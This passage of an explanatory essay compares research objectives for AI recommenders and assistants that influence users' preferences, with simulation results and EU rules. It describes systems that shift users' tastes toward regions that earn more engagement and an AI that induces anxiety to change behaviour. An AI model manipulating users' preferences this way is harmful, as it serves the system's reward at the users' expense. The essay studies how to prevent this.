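This works well for Charlie and his therapy chatbot if he would have come to question his unhealthy thought patterns anyway. The preferences the chatbot serves then change as his do, so it isn't rewarded for holding him back. But if he would never have questioned those patterns on his own, the chatbot isn't rewarded for helping him do so.

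The objective fails in Derek's case. Without the assistant, he would have kept longing to be a poet, so the objective scores every step by that longing, including steps in the years when he is actually miserable.

Whoever defines what life without the system would look like determines the result. A company can keep a random group of users off its system and measure how their preferences develop on average, but the formula requires knowing what a particular user would have wanted without the system, which the company cannot observe.

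### A ban on influence

A stricter objective admits only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).

Among these policies, the system picks the one with the highest real-time reward. Derek stays out of poetry. The reader gets ordinary news, because clickbait would have changed how the reader scores things later.

Under the ban, however, Diana stays on the couch, and in most of the paper's examples the only permitted policy is to do nothing. Moods and beliefs count as part of the person's development in the model, so the ban, taken literally, would stop a chatbot from cheering someone up, or from teaching them anything that changed how they scored a later step.

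### One privileged set of preferences

A designer could instead choose one set of preferences, θ*, and score everything by it. The trainer then nudges Diana if θ* is the energised Diana's preferences, and the system leaves Bob alone if θ* is the natural Bob's. Of the four objectives, only this one can give the popular answer in both cases, because the designer decides in each case which preferences count.

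Even if the designer chooses a sensible θ*, the person's preferences may move away from it. If θ* represents the ambitious Derek's preferences, the system makes him a poet, and he loses the preferences that justified doing so. If θ* is idealised, such as what Derek would want if he were fully informed and calm, nobody can ask that ideal Derek for ratings, so the designer would have to guess. That guess would then determine how the system treated every user to whom the company applied it.

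### Changes that every possible self accepts

The most cautious of the four objectives gives each self a veto. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

expected score of the policy under R_θ ≥ expected score of inaction under R_θ.

Their objective, ParetoUD, selects a passing policy that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another. The rule doesn't require comparing one self's points with another's, because each self compares the policy with inaction only on its own scale.

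The rule works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career he or she entered, but the undecided Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore allows an assistant to encourage either career, but doesn't determine which.

Bob's case shows why the rule often permits only inaction. Over ten steps, natural Bob scores inaction at 100. Showing him one conspiracy theory replaces a +10 with a −100 and lowers his total to −10, so he vetoes any policy that might show him one. Influenced Bob would welcome such a policy, but his approval cannot override the veto. Inaction always passes because it is never worse than itself, and no other policy can pass if inaction is the single best policy for even one possible self.

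When every self a person could become has a veto, a policy is harder to approve the more possible selves there are. If each self had a 90% chance of accepting a policy, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 35% for ten selves and 0.5% for fifty. Real selves would agree more often because they have a lot in common. But some of the vetoes belong to selves who may never exist. For example, a lesson in checking sources might help natural Bob, but the conspiracy theorist he could have become could veto it.

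*Constructive Alignment* similarly criticizes the rule because it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. For a recommender, inaction is also hard to define, because a feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll, Foote and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice and call this somewhat arbitrary. If a company named its existing feed as the inactive choice, any possible self that liked the feed could veto a change to it.

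The vetoes can also allow a change that looks bad. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an AI system can get him to drink two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. The rule allows this, even though the original man would have scored drinking two units at 0 and the anxious man scores it at −5. Each self compares outcomes by its own standards, and none directly scores being made more anxious. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no explicit place for preferences about the change itself.

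### Penalising preference shifts

Some researchers have tried to build these ideas into recommenders, so far in simulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that before releasing a new recommender, companies predict how it would change its users. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate users step by step under the new recommender and estimate how their preferences would change.

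The researchers' ideal standard for judging these movements was the preferences people would develop if they could access and take in all content. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the researchers instead used the ones people would develop if a recommender showed them items at random. They then trained a recommender to maximise the sum of three scores, which measure how much the chosen items appeal to users as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have been with random items.

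They tested this on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. Users in some parts of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting users' tastes toward those parts.

| Recommender | Appeal to current users | To users as they were | To users after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
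| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences into one region of the circle. Users liked what it recommended there, but would not have liked it before their preferences changed. The penalty largely prevented this shift and reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe engagement as slightly lower, but the drop is about 30%, which few companies would consider small.

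Those figures come from training and scoring with the true rules of the simulated users, which no company would have. The researchers therefore repeated the test with their learned model of the users. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it estimated a combined score of 7.17 for the manipulative, unpenalised recommender trained on it, when the true score was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was nearly right. A company that relied on such estimates might see that the penalised version was better without seeing how bad the other one was.

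The researchers chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they say real settings may differ. Their method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The closest field evidence is probably Facebook's test of showing some users less borderline nudity, but Facebook penalised a type of video rather than a shift in preferences.

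### Path-specific objectives

A penalty discourages change whatever its cause. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, aim only to stop a system from using changes in people as a means to its reward. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. The system earns credit for the effects of its actions except those that run through the delicate part:

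value of an action = expected reward if the system takes it, with the delicate part set to what it would have been under a default action.

Their example is a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

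For a recommender, the delicate part is the user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topics more often.

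Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if their preferences are stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove but easy to disprove with an example. They imagine someone for whom the most interesting articles happen to be the ones that would radicalise them. But they suggest political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. The field experiments on political feeds only partly support this, since X's algorithm did shift some views.

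The method also resembles the natural-shift objective, so it can fail in the same way. If Derek's ambition is the delicate part, the assistant counts a poet's life as a success by the standards of a man who still longs for it. A company would also struggle to check the calculation, because ordinary experiments cannot in general identify path-specific effects over more than one step. Engineers need a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect. The designer must still choose which parts of a person count as delicate.

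### Meta-preferences

Some people welcome a change in their tastes. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that both the penalty and the path-specific method ignore meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually got him to like them would be helping him, but a penalty on unnatural shifts would count against it.

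In interpreting meta-preferences, Ashton and Franklin distinguish disapproving of a preference from wanting to be without it in future. A man who calls a soap opera his guilty pleasure dislikes something about his own enjoyment, but he may not want to stop enjoying the show.

Their practical proposal is that systems ask for consent. If a recommender can predict that a series of videos will change what someone wants, it could tell them and ask first, much as films carry ratings so that viewers know what to expect. It could also show people what it has inferred about them. Someone who watched three 1970s musicals with a visiting aunt could then indicate that they had not developed a new passion for them.

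The proposal's main attraction is that the user decides. But it depends on predictions like those in the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, which were least accurate for the recommender that users most needed to be warned about. It also relies on the user's preferences at the time they are asked. Derek, for example, would probably consent to being motivated, but he would still end up miserable.

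Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. For example, a new burger bar changes what Alice wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change both. But they admit that a recommender could influence the meta-preferences first and then change the preferences with the user's approval. Nobody knows how easy that would be, and their paper reports no experiment.

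### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment*, published in 2026, treats preference change as something to govern, on the grounds that AI systems will influence people whatever their designers intend. Its system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being within limits. Besides the cap on how far and how fast the system may shift people's preferences, the paper proposes these conditions:

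- The system must not cause too much conflict between the person's urges, goals, identity and values.
- The person, looking back at the end, must not regret the result too much.
- Factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences must not grow.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should favour keeping their options open.

Together these tests do better on the earlier examples than any single rule in the table. Converting Bob passes the regret test because he ends up pleased, but it fails the factual-error test if the conspiracy theories are false. Pushing Derek into poetry fails the regret test. Nudging Diana could pass every test if the cap on influence is high enough.

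That proviso matters a great deal, because a cap of zero would amount to the ban on influence and a very high cap would allow almost anything. The paper leaves the caps, the baseline and the measure of distance open, as research questions that involve value judgements. Whoever sets these would hold most of the power. The paper also warns that a baseline of non-intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence. The framework is a proposal, and the paper reports no experiments.

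The paper makes two suggestions that could be useful without its mathematics. The first is to separate what the algorithm does from how designers frame and present it, so that a company cannot blame its model for the effect of an autoplay button. The second is to set stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so a companion chatbot that remembers its user for years would face tighter limits than a tool that translates a menu.

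### Standards for an assistant

Under the standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, a good assistant does not have to decide which version of a person to obey. It might tell Derek that many people find the life hard, help him try it for a year, and help him leave if he wants to. It might remind Alice of what she asked for in January and then respect her decision.

This is roughly how a sensible friend behaves, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues find the comparison somewhat reassuring. People help one another acceptably as their preferences change, without any theory of which version of those preferences to serve. The researchers suggest that AI assistants might also manage acceptable trade-offs, even if no objective is provably the best.

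Even with these standards, it is hard to decide how firmly an assistant should remind Alice and when a change in her values has come from manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would leave these decisions to the people affected, but in practice companies write the instructions that raters follow.

Anthropic came closest to testing this approach when it examined its reward model for helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering replies, so a general standard of helpfulness may be too vague to protect people's values. Nobody has reported a trial comparing how users' preferences develop with an assistant trained on role standards and with one trained on thumbs-up ratings.

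### User controls and the law

User controls leave the choice to the user. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Platforms count as very large once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has designated them. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests. The Act does not make the version without profiling the default or specify what should replace the profile, so a platform could rank posts by date or general popularity.

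The experiment on X suggests that switching off a recommender limits its future influence but does not undo its past influence, because the accounts people followed under the algorithm stay in their chronological feeds. Many people may also never switch it off, since only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

A control also serves whichever preference the user has when she uses it. The woman who wants to be asleep by eleven can turn off personalised clips at breakfast and turn them on again at midnight. A self-imposed block that she could lift only in the morning would give her morning preference more weight, without the company having to decide which preference was right.

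Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the distortion leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It would clearly cover a chatbot that tricked someone into handing over their savings, but it fits slow preference shaping less well. If a feed openly and gradually gives a football fan a taste for angry posts over six months, it is hard to identify the decision it distorted.
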